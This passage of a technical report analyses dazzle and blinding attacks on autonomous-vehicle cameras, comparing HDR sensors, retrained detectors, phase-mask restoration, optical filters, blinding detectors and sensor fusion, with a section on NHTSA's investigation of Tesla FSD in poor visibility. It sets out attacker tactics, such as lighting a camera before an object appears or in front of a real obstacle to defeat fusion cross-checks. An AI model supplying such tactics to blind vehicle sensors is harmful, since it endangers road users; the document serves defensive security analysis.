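Saturation may be partial. In the example, the white face of the sign starts to clip when stray light reaches about 24,100 electrons per pixel, but the numerals remain darker than the face until stray light reaches about 26,000. A detector trained on washed-out signs might still read the number between these levels, although they differ by only about 8 percent. Stray light fades with distance from the lamp, so the partly clipped pixels form a ring around the saturated patch. The ring's width is only about 3 percent of the patch's radius, or about 9 pixels for a radius of 300 pixels. A sign would have to lie in this ring to benefit, and slightly more light would move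 the ring outwards.

Colour can preserve much more. Suppose a red laser produces 50 times as much signal in red pixels as in green ones. The green pixels then keep recording the numerals until the laser reaches about 50 times the strength that clips the red pixels. The green filter acts like the small photodiode in a split-pixel sensor. The colour differences in Kühr and colleagues' laser test fit this idea. This objection holds for a light of one colour and moderate strength. A white lamp removes the advantage because it saturates all the colour channels, as does a strong enough laser.

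Evidence can also come from outside the clipped pixels, as the table shows.

| Evidence | When it is enough | How an attacker could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Object's outline | The shape alone identifies the object, as with an eight-sided stop sign | A light strong enough to saturate the outline as well |
| Earlier frames | The camera recorded a fixed object before the light came on | A light that is already on when the object comes into view |
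| Other cameras | Another camera has a clear view of the object | Light that reaches those cameras too |
| Maps | The object is a permanent sign on an up-to-date map | Choosing an object that is not on the map |

Each source of evidence suits some objects better than others. A detector can recognise a speed-limit sign from its round outline, but the outline does not show the number. Earlier frames are more useful for signs, which do not move, than for pedestrians, who at 1.5 metres per second walk 3 metres in two seconds of blinding. Maps do not show pedestrians and may lack temporary signs.

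Little research has tested these sources against attacks. Kühr and colleagues cite a system that combines signs detected by a camera with signs from a digital map, but say the possible security benefit of adding data from digital signalling units is underexplored. They also cite printed patterns that can fool systems with several cameras. These patterns don't blind the cameras, but they show that extra cameras do not always fail independently.

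Prior knowledge of what scenes usually look like can sometimes make it possible to recover clipped values exactly. Sechaud, Jacques and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data*, prove that exact recovery is almost always possible if the signals are simple enough, each measurement mixes all parts of the signal at random, and the signal is weak enough that on average fewer than about 5 percent of the measurements clip. Recovery is much harder for a blinded camera because each pixel receives light mainly from one direction, so the unclipped pixels around a sign contain almost no trace of its numerals.

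Different optics can bring a camera closer to those conditions. *Single-shot HDR using conventional image sensor shutter functions and optical randomization* (2025) describes a camera whose optics scramble where light lands on a sensor with gradually varying exposure. Software can then fill in clipped pixels from valid ones that recorded neighbouring parts of the scene, relying less on assumptions about what scenes look like. This requires changing the camera, so a detector could not learn to do it. *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* (2026) makes the more general point that no reconstruction method can identify what the measurement has eliminated without outside information.

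A detector can also use outlines, earlier frames and maps with an HDR camera, so these sources make an ordinary camera equivalent to an HDR one only where they are enough by themselves to identify the object.

### Detail that the sensor records but the detector misses

The data-processing inequality also applies to every step after an HDR sensor records the sign. In the example, the sign's white face is about 4 percent brighter than its numerals, which is less than one step of the eight-bit logarithmic curve described earlier. After rounding, the face and numerals differ by one level or not at all. If they have the same value, the detector cannot distinguish them, just as if the sensor had clipped.

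Ordinary tone mapping aims to match human perception, according to *Real-time Tone Mapping*, so it is not designed to preserve faint differences beside a lamp. *Dark-ISP* (2025), a paper on low-light detection, replaces the usual processing with a small trainable module that works on the raw image, and reports better detection than existing methods on three low-light datasets. Those tests did not involve glare, but the same approach could preserve such differences.

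A detector can also fail to use information that is still in the image. In the modulo camera tests by Contreras and colleagues, one detector did no better on the most strongly brightened wrapped images than on clipped ones until software unwrapped them. Unwrapping made the images more like the ordinary photographs the detector had trained on, without adding any new measurements.

Engineers can deal with a mismatch between images and detector by processing the images to suit the detector or by training the detector on the new images. *ILLRAW* favours adapting raw images directly for detection, and argues that methods which only tune the image signal processor still depend too heavily on that processor. Processing and training both happen in software, so they can recover detail that the detector was overlooking but not detail lost to clipping in the sensor.

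### When a sensor and a detector can replace each other

Better images and better networks can partly compensate for each other, as long as the camera records the object. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed objects under different lighting and camera settings, then let software choose the settings that gave an image classifier the highest confidence. Better settings made up for up to a 50-fold difference in network size. In the earlier *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), a small network with the best camera settings outperformed a network with automatic exposure and about 120 times as many parameters. Both studies tested image classification in ordinary light, without blinding. Choosing settings by confidence would also be risky under attack, since strong light can produce wrong labels with high confidence,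 as it did for the building labelled as a train.

The speed-limit sign shows where this exchange stops working. The table assumes that stray light covers the whole sign evenly, that the detector has no evidence from elsewhere, and that it needs a contrast-to-noise ratio of 3 in each pixel. The HDR sensor is the idealised 120-decibel one from the earlier calculations.

| Stray light per pixel (electrons) | Ordinary sensor | HDR sensor | What could help |
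|---|---|---|---|
| Below 24,000 | Records the number | Records the number | Training can improve detection with either sensor |
| 24,000 to 26,000 | Loses the number gradually | Records the number | Training can replace some of the missing range |
| 26,000 to 190,000 | Clips completely | Records the number | HDR, with processing and a detector that can use its images |
| Above 190,000 | Clips completely | Number too faint in single pixels | HDR with software that averages over many pixels, up to a point |

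Between 26,000 and 190,000 electrons, an ordinary camera can match the HDR camera only if evidence from elsewhere identifies the number just as reliably. The HDR camera helps in this range only if its sensor records the difference and the detector can use it. For a stop sign with a visible outline, the ordinary camera may do just as well here. For a dark pedestrian, the extra range would make little difference, as the earlier calculation for a dim object showed.

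## Detectors and restoration networks trained for strong light

A detector can use only the detail that the sensor recorded, and a detector with ordinary training leaves much of it unused. To use more of it, engineers can add strong light to the detector's training pictures, give the detector raw sensor values, or put a second network in front of it to clean up the picture. One research group trained such a restoration network together with a new optical part for the camera, so its results depend on the optics as well as the training.

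### Training on simulated light

Feldman and colleagues showed that retraining a detector on artificial flashes can prepare it for real light, but the benefit depends on how closely the simulation matches a camera. The quickest method, pasting a bright patch over a finished photograph, leaves out the noise that the extra light would add. In the earlier stop sign example, 10,000 electrons of stray light cut the contrast-to-noise ratio from about 26 to 9. Brightening a finished picture by the same amount leaves the noise unchanged, so the ratio stays at about 26. The signs in such training pictures are therefore much easier to see than signs in real glare.

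Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, avoid this problem by adding the laser before the simulated sensor turns light into numbers. Apart from a small rounding term, their model of the recorded value is

s = min(s_max, ⌊G · min(C, e + n)⌋)

where e is the number of electrons from the scene and the laser together, n the noise, C the full-well capacity, G the gain and s_max the largest digital value. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. They used the model to train a restoration network, but the same steps could produce training pictures for a detector.

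Adversarial training goes further by searching for the most harmful light. For each training picture, the program looks for the light pattern that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

min_θ average[ max_a L(f_θ(x, a), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with adjustable values θ, x is the scene, a is the added light, y is the correct answer and L is the size of the error. If the search tries 20 patterns per picture, the detector has to run 20 times before each adjustment. The result also depends on which patterns the search may try, so a detector trained only against white lamps may still fail under a green laser. No choice of patterns helps where clipping has made two different signs identical in the image.

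Raw sensor values can help because they bypass the tone-mapping curve. With 10,000 electrons of stray light over the stop sign, the eight-bit logarithmic curve described earlier puts the lettering and the red face fewer than two levels apart. In a ten-bit raw image from the same sensor, they are about 40 levels apart. Once the lettering and the face both clip, the raw image is no better than the processed one. *Dark-ISP* tested raw images only in low light, but Tesla has made a strong claim for raw values in glare.

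### A mask that spreads the laser's light

Peng and colleagues' NeuSee system places a thin transparent plate with a shaped surface, called a phase mask or diffractive optical element, at the lens. A plain lens concentrates a distant laser onto a few pixels, but the plate delays some parts of the incoming light more than others, which spreads the laser over a large patch. A network then restores the picture. The 2024 predecessor, *Learning to See Through Dazzle*, used a fixed mask that spread the laser over many hundreds of pixels and lowered its peak intensity on the sensor a thousandfold.

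The mask spreads light from every point in the scene, including the road and the signs. An evenly lit surface keeps its brightness, because each pixel gains about as much light from neighbouring points as it loses. A lone bright point has no equally bright neighbours, so its peak falls. A mask that absorbs almost no light can therefore weaken a laser a thousandfold without darkening the road, but it also blurs the picture.

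Software can partly undo the blur because engineers know how the mask spreads light. The predecessor uses a method called Wiener deconvolution, which multiplies detail of a given fineness by

g = H / (H² + q)

where H is the fraction of contrast that the mask lets through at that fineness and q the ratio of noise power to signal power. (In the full version, H is a complex number, because the mask can also shift detail sideways.) Suppose the mask passes a tenth of the contrast in a stop sign's lettering and q is 0.01. Then g is 5, and the software recovers half of the original contrast.

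Deconvolution does not recover the original contrast-to-noise ratio. The mask reduces the difference between the lettering and the red face from 1,000 electrons to 100, while the noise is about 32. Deconvolution amplifies both equally, so the ratio stays at about 3, compared with 26 without the mask. A restoration network can suppress some of the noise by using what it has learned about typical pictures, but part of the detail then comes from the training set. A permanently fitted mask would also blur every picture the camera takes, even on the many trips without a laser attack.

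### Why spreading the light does not always help

Peng and colleagues trained NeuSee for lasers with a peak up to a million times the sensor's saturation level, measured without the mask. With their lens and sensor, a green laser at that maximum delivers enough light to saturate about 4.6 million pixels, more than the sensor's 4.2 million, so it would saturate the whole picture even if the light were spread perfectly evenly. A clean plain lens would saturate a patch only about 130 pixels wide, covering 0.3 percent of the sensor, if diffraction alone spread the light.

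At that strength, spreading the light further can saturate more pixels. If a mask spread the light evenly over 100,000 pixels, each would receive 46 times its capacity, and about seven times as many pixels would saturate as with the plain lens. With a laser a thousand times weaker, the same mask would use less than 5 percent of each pixel's capacity and saturate none. The real masks spread light unevenly, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Spreading protects the sensor from damage at any strength, but it preserves more of the picture only below a certain laser strength.

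The predecessor's mask has the same limitation. It lowers the peak a thousandfold, so with a laser at a million times the saturation level, the brightest part of the pattern is still a thousand times too bright for the sensor. The network then has to fill in the saturated pixels as well as remove the blur.

Both papers describe a million times saturation as the point where damage may begin, which is cautious for the simulated sensor. With its exposure of 0.1 seconds, that level is about 2 watts per square centimetre at the sensor. The CMOS sensor described earlier was damaged at 73,000 watts per square centimetre, so for a sensor like that one, these experiments are mainly about dazzle.

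### What the predecessor achieved on real hardware

The predecessor's restoration network has three parts. The first removes noise, fills in saturated pixels and extends the picture beyond its edges, because the mask spreads some light outside the frame. The second removes the blur by deconvolution. The third refines the result, first at a coarse scale and then at a fine one. The first and third parts are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces a picture and another is trained to distinguish it from a real one. The researchers trained three variants on simulated laser pictures made from 10,000 greyscale photographs and compared them with 11 other restoration networks.

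They also built a laboratory camera with a programmable device in place of a glass mask. They used it to photograph one scene twice, once without a laser and once with a red laser at about 10,000 times the sensor's saturation level. Even after the laser light was spread out, its brightest part was still about ten times too bright for the sensor.

The table gives each network's average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 · log₁₀(1 / M), where M is the mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Higher values mean smaller errors. The simulated set contained 7,000 pictures, made from 1,000 scenes, each at seven laser strengths from zero to a million times saturation.

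| Restoration network | Simulation (dB) | Laboratory (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| SGAN-F (predecessor's frequency variant) | 27.67 | 22.13 |
| DeepRFT | 26.76 | 22.77 |
| SGAN-E (predecessor's enhanced variant) | 26.71 | 24.80 |
| MIMO-UNet | 24.81 | 24.85 |
| SGAN-B (predecessor's basic variant) | 24.77 | 26.03 |
| Uformer | 22.57 | 23.75 |
| MPRNet | 19.45 | 20.75 |

SGAN-F, the best network in simulation, was one of the worst in the laboratory, where its typical error almost doubled, from about 4 percent of the brightness range to 8. The laboratory laser was a hundred times weaker than the strongest simulated one, so laser strength does not explain the larger error. The researchers suggest that the cause was reflections inside the lens, which the simulation left out.

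Networks trained to reproduce fine detail also left traces of the laser pattern in the restored laboratory pictures. The simpler networks gave cleaner pictures but lost fine detail. A detector could mistake a leftover pattern for an edge or an object, while lost detail could hide a distant sign. The laboratory test used only one scene, so its ranking of the networks may not hold elsewhere, but it reversed the simulated ranking, which is a good reason to distrust a ranking based only on simulation.

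### What NeuSee adds

In NeuSee, Peng and colleagues replaced the fixed mask with one whose shape a network learns. NeuSee covers the visible spectrum, while its predecessor worked with a single wavelength of red light. The simulation splits each of 100,000 colour photographs into 31 wavelength bands and adds a laser of varying colour, strength and position. It also adds flare from dirt, scratches and grease, which could reduce the mismatch that affected the predecessor.

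Training has two stages because the objectives for the mask and the restoration network partly conflict. The first stage trains both together and optimizes the mask to weaken the laser while letting the background through. The second stage keeps the mask fixed and trains the restoration network to make its output match the original scene.

NeuSee's reported gain of 10.1 percent is a reduction in L1 error, the average absolute difference between the restored and true pictures, on a simulated test set of 7,000 pictures. The comparison system was a single half-ring mask optimised by a genetic algorithm. If that system's average error were 5 percent of the brightness range, NeuSee's would be about 4.5 percent. Peng and colleagues cite several other learned masks, including three from 2024 and 2025, but the 10.1 percent gain was not measured against them.

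The size of the optical improvement is less clear. The text states that NeuSee suppresses visible laser light five times as strongly as the half-ring mask on average, but a figure caption gives a factor of 100. If the half-ring mask lowers the peak a thousandfold at every wavelength, a laser at a million times saturation would still reach about 200 times saturation if the factor is five and 10 times if it is 100, so some pixels would clip in either case.

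All of NeuSee's reported results are simulated, although the simulated sensor matches a laboratory camera. Neither paper reports running an object detector on the restored pictures, so they provide evidence about image quality under a laser but not about how many signs or pedestrians a vehicle would detect.

The simulated camera also has a much narrower field of view than a vehicle camera. Its lens and sensor dimensions give a field of about 3 degrees, compared with 102 degrees for the test camera that Kühr and colleagues built. The network processed images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. If an image of that size covered 102 degrees, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide would be only about two pixels across at 50 metres.

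A full-resolution version would need much more computation. The predecessor's networks processed 25 pictures per second at 256 by 256 pixels. An 8-megapixel vehicle camera produces about 122 times as many pixels, so each picture would take about 5 seconds on the same hardware if processing time grew in proportion to the number of pixels. Faster chips and smaller networks could shorten this, but the published speed does not show that the method could run fast enough for a moving car.

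### Whether the optics or the network did the work

The mask and the network both contributed, according to the two papers' comparisons. The predecessor tested 14 networks with the same mask, and their simulated scores ranged from 19.45 to 27.67 decibels, so the choice of network matters a lot. In NeuSee's visual comparison, the images from the half-ring mask were also processed by a GAN with the same type of architecture. If the 10.1 percent gain was measured with the same set-up, much of it probably came from the learned mask and from training it together with the network.

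To separate the effect of the mask from that of the restoration network, a study would need to test a plain lens and a mask, each with and without restoration. The network for the plain lens should be trained separately, because one trained to undo a mask's blur would fail on sharp pictures for reasons unrelated to strong light. The plain lens with restoration matters most to a carmaker, because it is the only version that could improve existing cameras through software alone.

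The optical part changes which pixels saturate before the network receives the image, much as HDR does by other means, so it is not evidence that training can replace a better sensor. A mask and an HDR sensor could work together, because a sensor with 412 times the saturation level would leave far fewer clipped pixels to fill in under the mask's pattern.

### How restoration can erase or invent an object

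A network trained to minimise absolute error tends to erase rare objects. Suppose a white patch hides part of a road, and a pedestrian stood there in 5 percent of similar training scenes. A network that always fills in empty road is wrong in 5 percent of those scenes, compared with 95 percent if it always draws a pedestrian. Filling in empty road therefore gives the lower average error, although it leaves out every pedestrian.

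The adversarial part of the training rewards pictures that look real, which discourages blurred compromises, but an empty road and a road with a pedestrian can both look real. If the surroundings resemble training scenes that contained a person, the network may add one. It could also turn a ghost of the laser into a plausible lamp or sign. The detector then receives an ordinary-looking picture and cannot distinguish the parts the camera recorded from the parts the network invented, unless the restoration software also passes on a map of the clipped pixels.

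Such errors barely change average image-quality scores. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 60 pixels of a 256-by-256 picture and differs from the background by 30 percent of the brightness range. Erasing the pedestrian would lower a score of 27.67 decibels, SGAN-F's simulated average, by only 0.2 decibels, much less than the difference between most of the networks in the table.

A better test would use pairs of scenes that are identical except for what lies behind the saturated patch. One scene might have a pedestrian where the other has empty road, or both might have speed-limit signs with different numbers. Testers would run the same detector on the original, dazzled and restored pictures, and count missed objects and false detections separately. If clipping makes the two dazzled pictures in a pair identical, at least one restored picture must be wrong.

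Testing on empty scenes matters as much as testing on scenes with objects. If restoration produces no false objects in 300 independent empty scenes, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 30 frames per second, a 1 percent rate would still mean a false object about every three seconds if errors were independent. Testers should also check whether false objects last from frame to frame, since a tracker is more likely to accept those that do.

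The test should report results for objects inside the clipped area separately from those outside it. Otherwise, a good overall detection rate could come entirely from objects that the camera had recorded.

### Tesla's photon counts and crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of FSD crashes in reduced visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates camera degradation in glare.

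The term can mislead, because Tesla's change may have little to do with the photon-counting sensors described earlier. Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*, a second-hand account on a vendor's blog, reports that a version of FSD released in January 2022 began giving one of its networks ten-bit sensor values instead of eight-bit pictures from the image signal processor. Recall reportedly improved by 3.9 percent and precision by 1.7 percent. Those figures measure the network's overall performance, not its performance in glare.

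If that account is right, the change could preserve faint differences that tone mapping would have removed. Basenor also claims that the method leaves no blown-out highlights, but Tesla could achieve that only with a sensor or exposure that kept the bright areas below saturation.

Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on the technique in July 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked the regulator to withhold the material because it revealed details of Tesla's cameras and software, including data recorded in low visibility. Companies often protect such information, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the material.

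The investigation mainly concerns a different part of the system, which allegedly fails to detect when FSD's cameras have degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions that included glare and airborne obscurants such as fog or dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

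These findings raise concerns about relying only on cameras in poor visibility, but they do not show how many crashes involved saturated pixels. Fog and dust reduce contrast even with a perfect sensor. The camera could also have recorded a vehicle well enough for a better detector to find it, or the software could have recognised that the picture was poor but failed to warn the driver. Telling these cases apart would require raw recordings from the crashes.

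Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects degraded visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had had it. That estimate applies only to the update, so it is not evidence that photon counting would have prevented those three crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

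On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. According to the opening summary, the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of direct photon counting, including how far it reduces the effects of glare. The regulator wanted to know which vehicles had the capability, whether it was active in each crash and whether it would have improved detection. It also requested detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and counts of correct and false alarms from the software that recognises poor visibility. It also asked whether a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that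 FSD "can operate in all conditions" was accurate.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA could make its claim to have eliminated glare degradation testable. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on photon counting and the individual crashes. The investigation was still open then. These documents contain no public test data to support either Tesla's claim or the opposite claim, that photon counting does not help.

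### Comparing a better detector with a better sensor

Even complete answers from Tesla might not show whether a carmaker should improve the sensor or the detector, because FSD's cameras, networks and warning software have all changed over time. The controlled experiments don't show this either, because each varied only part of the system. Kühr and colleagues varied the HDR setting, Feldman and colleagues varied the software, and Peng and colleagues varied the optics and the restoration network.

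A comparison would test an ordinary camera and an HDR camera under the same light, each with a standard detector and with one trained on strong light. The results from the ordinary camera would show how much training helps on its own, and comparing the two cameras with retrained detectors would show how much a better sensor adds after retraining. Repeating the tests at several light levels would show where retraining stops helping, and so how much protection a carmaker can get from software before it has to replace the camera.

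## Filters, blinding detection and other sensors

When a light is too bright for a camera's sensor to record, a carmaker can still try to keep the light off the sensor, use software to detect that the camera is blinded, or let the vehicle continue without relying on that camera. All three measures can work alongside HDR.

### Filters for known wavelengths

An infrared filter is the simplest optical protection. It defeated the spinning infrared display described earlier, but it lets through visible light from a lamp or laser. A grey filter, which dims all colours equally, helps no more than a shorter exposure, because it dims the sign as much as the lamp.

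A narrow-band filter blocks a few wavelengths very strongly. It works well in a laboratory, where people know which laser is in use, but on a road they usually don't, as Ritt, Walter and Eberle point out in *Research on Laser Protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB*. Filters for visible light also distort colours, so a filter against red lasers could darken red traffic lights. A narrow-band filter does almost nothing against a white lamp. If the lamp's light is spread evenly over the 300 nanometres of the visible range and the filter removes 10 of them, 97 percent still gets through.

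Optical power limiters use materials that become less transparent when intense light hits them, so designers don't need to know the light's wavelength in advance. They can protect a sensor from damage, but Ritt and colleagues found that they usually respond only to light far stronger than the light that dazzles a camera. They also have to sit at or near a point where the optics focus the light, so a simple coating on the windscreen would not work.

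The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tested newer filters on military cameras. According to *UK's DSTL researching materials to better protect optical sensors against laser attack* (2022), several devices gave protection over a wide range of laser intensities, even after many exposures. The report gives no attenuation figures or designs, and does not distinguish protection against dazzle from protection against damage. It is therefore weak evidence that these filters would suit a vehicle camera, which most needs protection against dazzle.

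### Mirrors that remove a laser from the picture

Fraunhofer IOSB, a German optics research institute, built a camera that can block a laser of unknown colour. The lens focuses the scene onto an array of tiny tilting mirrors instead of directly onto the sensor. A grating in front of the array spreads the light from each point into a spectrum, so the laser lands on a few mirrors and the other colours from the same point land elsewhere. A controller tilts those few mirrors to send the laser light out of the camera. Another grating then recombines the remaining colours into a picture.

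The mirrors weakened laser light by 45.5 decibels on average, a factor of about 35,000. For optical attenuation, the institute's researchers multiply the logarithm by 10 rather than the 20 used for dynamic range. If all the laser light reaching the sensor were weakened by this factor, and only diffraction spread it, the saturated patch would be about 33 times narrower, compared with 7.4 times narrower for the idealised 120-decibel sensor.

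The measured benefit depended on how much of the picture needed protection. In *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*, Ritt and Eberle (2017) aimed lasers at the camera through a hole in a chart of triangles, and a program had to find which way each triangle pointed. The mirrors greatly raised the light level needed to hide triangles one degree from the laser, but raised it only a little for those three degrees away. Protecting the larger area required tilting many more mirrors, which reduced contrast and colour so much that the program could no longer recognise the triangles. These are best-case results, because Ritt and Eberle tilted the number of mirrors that worked best for each light level.

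In an outdoor trial, a weak red laser 73 metres away blinded a large part of the central view. After the mirrors responded, even the person operating the laser was visible. The structural similarity index, which measures how closely a picture's structure matches an undazzled reference, rose by 33 percent. But the index can be misleading: on the laboratory charts, it rose slightly when the laser turned almost the whole picture white, because a white picture resembles a mostly white chart.

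The design would be hard to use in a car. Its optics pass only 26 percent of the light, so the example stop sign's lettering would produce about 360 electrons instead of 1,400. Its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 36 to about 17 even with no laser present. The field of view is 8.6 by 5.2 degrees, a small fraction of what a wide-angle vehicle camera covers. The controller takes tens of milliseconds to react, so a single short pulse is over before the mirrors move. A white lamp's spectrum would cover many more mirrors than a laser's, and tilting them all would also remove colours from other objects.

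### Separate cameras for separate colours

Fraunhofer IOSB's other design splits the incoming light into blue, green and red bands and sends each to its own sensor. If a laser saturates one sensor, the software leaves out the clipped pixels and averages the corresponding pixels from the other two, so the combined picture keeps the detail.

An ordinary colour sensor also separates colours, but much less sharply. In the mirror camera's colour sensor, a red laser produces only about 4.5 times as much signal in red pixels as in green ones, so a moderately stronger laser saturates both. The three-band camera's filters weaken light from outside each band by a factor of about a million. In the triangle test, the lasers noticeably affected only the smallest triangles.

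Under a red laser, this camera would keep most of the contrast in a stop sign, because the sign's lettering and face differ mainly in green and blue. Lasers of several colours or a white lamp could still blind all three sensors. The prototype also produces a black-and-white picture, so its software would need changing to report the colour of a traffic light. Ritt and Eberle could test it with only two of the four laboratory lasers, because the wavelengths of the other two fell into the gaps between the bands.

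The optics in the beam-splitter prototype pass 83 to 90 percent of the light in each band, so it is more practical than the mirrors for night driving. But it needs three sensors, and it too has a field of view under 9 degrees. The sensors in both prototypes had an HDR mode, but the researchers left it off, so the tests don't show how much optical protection would add to HDR.

### Noticing that the camera is blind

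A large area of clipped pixels in the raw image is an obvious warning sign of an attack, but low sun and headlamps also cause clipping. An HDR sensor clips less often in ordinary traffic, so its clipping should be a more reliable sign, though researchers have mostly tried others.

*Autonomous Vehicles Camera Blinding Attack Detection Using Sequence Modelling and Predictive Analytics* (D H and Ansari, 2020) describes a network trained to predict the next video frame. The software reports blinding if the actual frame differs too much from the prediction. Leaving a tunnel might cause a false alarm, and the software might miss a light that brightens slowly, because each frame would resemble the last.

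Other methods look for the marks a laser leaves in an image. *Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025) locates areas with the high contrast and low variation typical of laser beams and spots. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) combines statistical and geometric features to find streaks and spots from a laser with fixed settings. It also reports that such a laser interferes with how software combines camera and lidar data.

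Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested blinding detection on a small, moving research car. They blinded its depth camera with a laser and trained seven standard classifiers to separate normal driving data from data recorded during the attack. The table gives the result for the best classifier. A dash means the published description gives no figure.

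| Study | What the software detects | Result | Time needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D H and Ansari | Frames unlike the prediction | Detection reported, no rate | – | – |
| Chi and Msahli | Laser beams and spots | 70–75% of altered street signs, 80% of other objects | About 24 ms for spots, 57 ms for beams | – |
| Solanki and colleagues | Fixed laser streaks and spots | Over 90% accuracy | "Real time" on a compact computer | – |
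| Tsai and colleagues | Abnormal data during blinding | 89% of attack samples | – | About 22% of normal samples |

All four methods raise an alarm, but none restores the picture. The accuracy figures are hard to use because the false-alarm rates are missing. If half the test pictures contain a laser, a method with 90 percent accuracy might miss no attacks and still raise an alarm on a fifth of the clean pictures.

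The 22 percent false alarm rate in the last row follows from the precision of 0.801, the recall of 0.894 and the numbers of normal and attack samples that Tsai and colleagues report. They also adjusted the alarm threshold on one part of the data, which gave a false alarm rate of 3.98 percent with no missed attacks. Attacks made up 78 percent of that part but 49 percent of the whole dataset, although the method they describe for dividing the data should have kept the proportions equal. The lower rate therefore needs confirming on new drives.

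Even a false alarm rate of 3.98 percent would be too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. If one sample in 10,000 came from a real attack and the detector caught all of them, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help with isolated errors, but a low sun could cause a long run of false alarms.

In another attack on the same research car, Tsai and colleagues tampered with its detection software. The car detected the tampering within 0.030 seconds and restored a clean copy in another 0.002 seconds. Those times do not apply to blinding, where a clean copy would not help because it would receive the same blinded picture.

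### How a blinded camera misleads sensor fusion

Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can still detect many obstacles when a camera is blinded. Whether the vehicle reacts depends on how the fusion software combines their data with the camera's. The software can exclude a camera that stops sending pictures, but a blinded camera keeps sending them on time and in the right format, so the software may treat an empty list of detections as evidence of a clear road.

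Suppose the software combines a camera and a radar by multiplying their odds:

p / (1 − p) = [p_c / (1 − p_c)] · [p_r / (1 − p_r)]

where p is the combined probability of an obstacle, p_c the probability from the camera alone and p_r that from the radar alone. The rule assumes that the two sensors err independently and that an obstacle and a clear road were equally likely beforehand. If the radar gives 80 percent and the blinded camera 2 percent, the combined probability is only about 8 percent. If the software knows that the camera is blind, it can set p_c to 50 percent, which carries no information, and the result remains 80 percent. Detecting the blinding can therefore matter even when the picture is beyond repair.

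Real fusion networks can depend on the camera even more directly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on recorded drives. Strongly blurring the front camera's pictures lowered one object detector's mean average precision from 0.473 to 0.353. In a separate test, removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered the same detector's score only from 0.575 to 0.559. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera picture first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a stopped car, the software may discard the radar's measurement of it.

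These tests used blur and lens distortion, not blinding light, so the loss may differ. The loss may also be larger directly ahead than on average. The score levelled off near 0.35 under several kinds of blur, perhaps because the other cameras' images were still sharp.

Cross-checks between sensors can cause a similar error. One defence against false lidar objects rejects any that the camera does not confirm. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) warns that in poor light this check would discard real obstacles that the camera had missed. An attacker could cause the same error by shining a lamp at the camera from in front of a real obstacle. A safer rule would apply the check only where the camera's picture is known to be good.

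*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes an attack on the lidar of a full-size autonomous vehicle that also had working cameras. The vehicle made an emergency stop when the attack put the lidar into an error state, but it hit a real obstacle when the attack removed that obstacle from otherwise plausible lidar data. A camera that reported its own blinding would give the vehicle a chance to fail in the safer way, by stopping.

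### What other sensors can replace

Radar measures distance and speed well in darkness, glare and fog, but Khan and colleagues note that it has lower angular resolution than cameras and lidar. Lidar measures shape precisely. Neither sensor can read the number on a speed-limit sign or detect the colour of a traffic light, so the vehicle needs another camera or a map for these.

A narrow laser beam may hit only one of two cameras. A lamp will usually reach both, but if the second camera has a different exposure or viewing angle, its saturated patch may not cover the sign.

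*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) recommends relying more on radar and thermal cameras when ordinary cameras work poorly. A thermal camera records heat, so it could show a pedestrian in dark clothes, the kind of object that HDR protects least. It would be of little use for reading signs, because printed lettering has nearly the same temperature as the rest of the sign. The recommendation is reasonable, but it comes from work on lidar attacks and was not tested under blinding light.

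If no other sensor can do the camera's job, the vehicle can slow down. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car that can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead can travel at up to about 65 kilometres per hour. If blinding cuts the detection distance to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 39.

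A complete stop is the last resort. It protects against hitting obstacles ahead, but it may leave the car standing in traffic, and it lets anyone with a lamp stop cars. Frequent false alarms would also stop cars, even without an attacker. Slowing down first and stopping only if the blinding persists would reduce these problems.

### Recording HDR in a risk assessment

Carmakers can use ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive security standard, to record how such measures fit together. In the assessment, the carmaker chooses how to combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The table shows an example entry for a stop sign blinded at short range, with illustrative ratings.

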